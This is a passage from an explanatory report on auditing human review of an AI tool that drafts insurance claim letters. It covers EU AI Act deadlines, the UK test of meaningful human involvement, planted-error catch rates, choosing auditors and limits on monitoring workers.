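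Deployers may also lack the information they need for oversight. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at a bank to turn the provider's duties into questions that developers of recruitment software can ask themselves. They point out that a company building such software on another company's AI model may be unable to get the technical details it needs to show compliance. The employer deploying the software then struggles to oversee it, because the supplier can't fully describe the system either.

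### When the EU duties start, and which tools they miss

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays to the technical standards and national authorities that compliance depends on. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A listed system that reaches the market before December 2027 deadline is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 might therefore remain exempt for years.

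The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Software that ranks job applicants, marks students' work or prices life or health insurance is normally on the list. Everyday tools that write emails, summarise meetings, suggest code or draft commercial contracts generally fall outside the high-risk duties. The claims office's tool for home insurance letters would too, even if the office were in the EU. Classification depends more on the use than on the technology, so a model that isn't on the list when it drafts rejection emails could be on it if it were used to choose which applicants to reject.

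One broader duty already applies to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their AI systems. Until July 2026, they had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, they only have to take measures to support that understanding. An auditor can therefore ask what training took place, but the law no longer requires staff to reach a particular level of knowledge.

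### The UK test of meaningful involvement

UK data protection law comes closer to testing whether the reviewer did anything. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about a person counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records.

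The UK's data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, describes what human oversight involves in its AI guidance, which predates the 2025 Act. Reviewers must play an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation, consider all the available information and any other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to overrule the system.

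A signature alone does not meet this test. If a handler only glances at a letter telling a family that the insurer won't rehouse them, then signs it, the insurer may have made a solely automated decision without realising it. An auditor can look for evidence of active review, for example by checking whether the handler opened the surveyor's report and whether handlers ever overturn a refusal.

Catch rates help show whether a handler was meaningfully involved, but they can't settle the question, because the law applies to each decision and a catch rate summarizes hundreds. A handler who studied the whole file but missed a mistake was still meaningfully involved, unlike one who approved a correct letter without reading it.

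### An audit programme for the claims office

Before the audit starts, the head of claims and the auditor should agree in writing on the minimum acceptable catch rate. If they wait for the results, a manager who sees 50% may find reasons to accept it. The break-even catch rate is 40% on the simplest assumptions, but about 60% if handlers also spoil some good drafts, so suppose they choose 60%.

| Step | What the auditor does | Finding that triggers action | Action |
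|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reads the workflow map, supplier's instructions and known faults, update history, targets, training material and error log | Nobody has the authority to switch the tool off | Suspend the tool until a named person does |
| Records | Compares drafts, final letters and original sources for a sample of cases | The same error appears in three or more letters | Search all letters since the last update, correct them and tell the supplier |
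| Planted errors | Has 200 errors planted over 40 working days | Handlers catch 106 or fewer | A second person checks every letter that refuses or reduces a payment until a retest succeeds |
| Recheck | Has 400 sent letters checked again from scratch | More than 12 are wrong, or 3% | Find out which errors got through, and whether the planted ones were too easy |
| Interviews | Talks to handlers alone and watches them check a letter | Handlers skip checks to meet the target | Lower the target or remove low-risk letters from the queue |

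If the office has filled in the Dagstuhl template, it can start with that document. The auditor should also ask for documents that people don't usually think of as part of oversight, such as the bonus scheme, which may reward speed, and the supplier's contract, which might not require the supplier to announce a new model.

The auditor should choose the records herself. A useful sample might combine 100 random letters, every approval made in under a minute, every letter the office later corrected, and a selection of any drafts sent without review. She should get the policy wording from the department that issues it, because if she used the link in the claim file, she would repeat the handlers' mistake and pass all nine letters with the wrong excess.

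With 200 planted errors, the office can be reasonably confident that the true catch rate is above 60% if handlers find at least 134, and below 60% if they find 106 or fewer. A result in between is inconclusive, so the office should plant more errors and have a second person check the riskiest letters in the meantime.

Handlers can pass on their total score while missing most errors of a serious type. Suppose 40 of the planted errors are missing paragraphs on the right to appeal. If handlers find 12 of those and 128 of the other 160, they reach 140 and pass, but most customers whose letters lack the paragraph would never learn that they can appeal. So the office should also set a minimum detection rate for each type of error that does serious harm.

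In interviews, watching staff do a task is more reliable than asking them about it. The auditor can give a handler a letter and ask to be shown where the sum comes from. She can also ask when the handler last rejected a draft and how that affected the handler's daily count. During a quiet hour, she can have the team leader switch the tool off, which may reveal a practical obstacle, such as the only person with the password being on holiday.

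Rechecking 400 letters takes about 4,000 minutes, and planting 200 errors takes perhaps 3,000 more at 15 minutes each. Each wrong letter counts as 360 lost minutes, so the audit saves more time than it takes if it prevents about 20 of them, or roughly three days' worth at the current rate. The office should repeat the planted-error test at least once a year, and whenever the supplier changes the model or managers change the target.

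### Inside or outside auditors

An auditor from inside the insurer knows the systems, can plant errors all year and costs less. But she may report to the manager who bought the tool, and she may share her colleagues' assumptions about which mistakes matter. An outside auditor has less to fear from a bad result, although the insurer still pays her fee. She also has only a few weeks, so she is more inclined to review documents than to run tests.

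A firm's own inspections of its audits can give different results from a regulator's. The FRC noted that the results of BDO's internal inspections had recently improved, while the share of BDO audits that satisfied the FRC's inspectors stayed at 50% for two years running. This doesn't prove that the internal inspectors were too lenient, because the numbers are small and the two sets of inspections may have covered different audits.

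Outside inspectors also differ in their results. At the smaller firms in the annual review, 46% of audits satisfied the FRC and 92% satisfied the professional bodies. The FRC suggests that part of the gap is due to its inspecting larger and more complex audits. Pass rates can therefore depend as much on who selects the audits as on who inspects them.

Internal staff at the claims office could plant the errors and keep the records, while an outsider chooses the letters to recheck, tests some of the answer key and recalculates the catch rate once a year. Neither should have designed the workflow. The outsider's own technology may need attention too. In November 2026, the FRC issued guidance on how audit firms can stay independent when they use AI and other technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

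### When an audit becomes surveillance

The records that show whether handlers check letters also show when each handler arrived, paused and slowed down, so a manager could easily use an audit of the process to rank staff. This would be unfair, because 20 planted errors per handler are far too few to tell a careless person from an unlucky one. It would also spoil the audit, because handlers who fear a bad ranking will warn one another about suspected tests and stop reporting their own mistakes.

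UK data protection law limits such monitoring. An employer needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose, must collect no more than that purpose requires, and must tell workers what it collects and why. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers, the employer must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The regulator's guidance on monitoring workers allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. An office can plant errors within these rules if it announces the programme, even though it keeps the individual test letters secret.

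In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They should have examined, among other things, whether he had received advance notice, how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a good reason and whether something less intrusive would have worked. An auditor can check her own plan against the same criteria. For instance, she needs to know whether a handler opened the file, but hardly ever needs a recording of the handler's screen.

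Labour law adds safeguards that vary by country. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In the UK, a dismissal based on a few missed test letters could be unfair, and a minimum speed could discriminate against a handler whose disability slows her reading.

Using AI to monitor reviewers could create legal duties that don't apply to the drafting tool, because the EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so an EU employer can't use a webcam tool to judge whether a reviewer looks bored.

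The claims office can avoid most of these problems by reporting results for the whole team. The auditor needs to know whether two handlers account for most of the misses, but she can use codes instead of names and keep the list that matches them away from managers. Codes give limited protection in an office of ten, where a team leader may recognise someone from her shifts, so the auditor should keep the detailed records to herself and delete them after the audit. Handlers should be able to see their own results and dispute the answer key.

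The hard case is a handler who, according to her records, approves every letter within five seconds. The office can't ignore this, because customers are at risk, but it also can't discipline her after promising that the audit will never affect anyone. Before the audit, it should decide what conduct would lead to a separate investigation and tell staff and their representatives. When a case like hers arises, it should first check whether she had time to do anything else.
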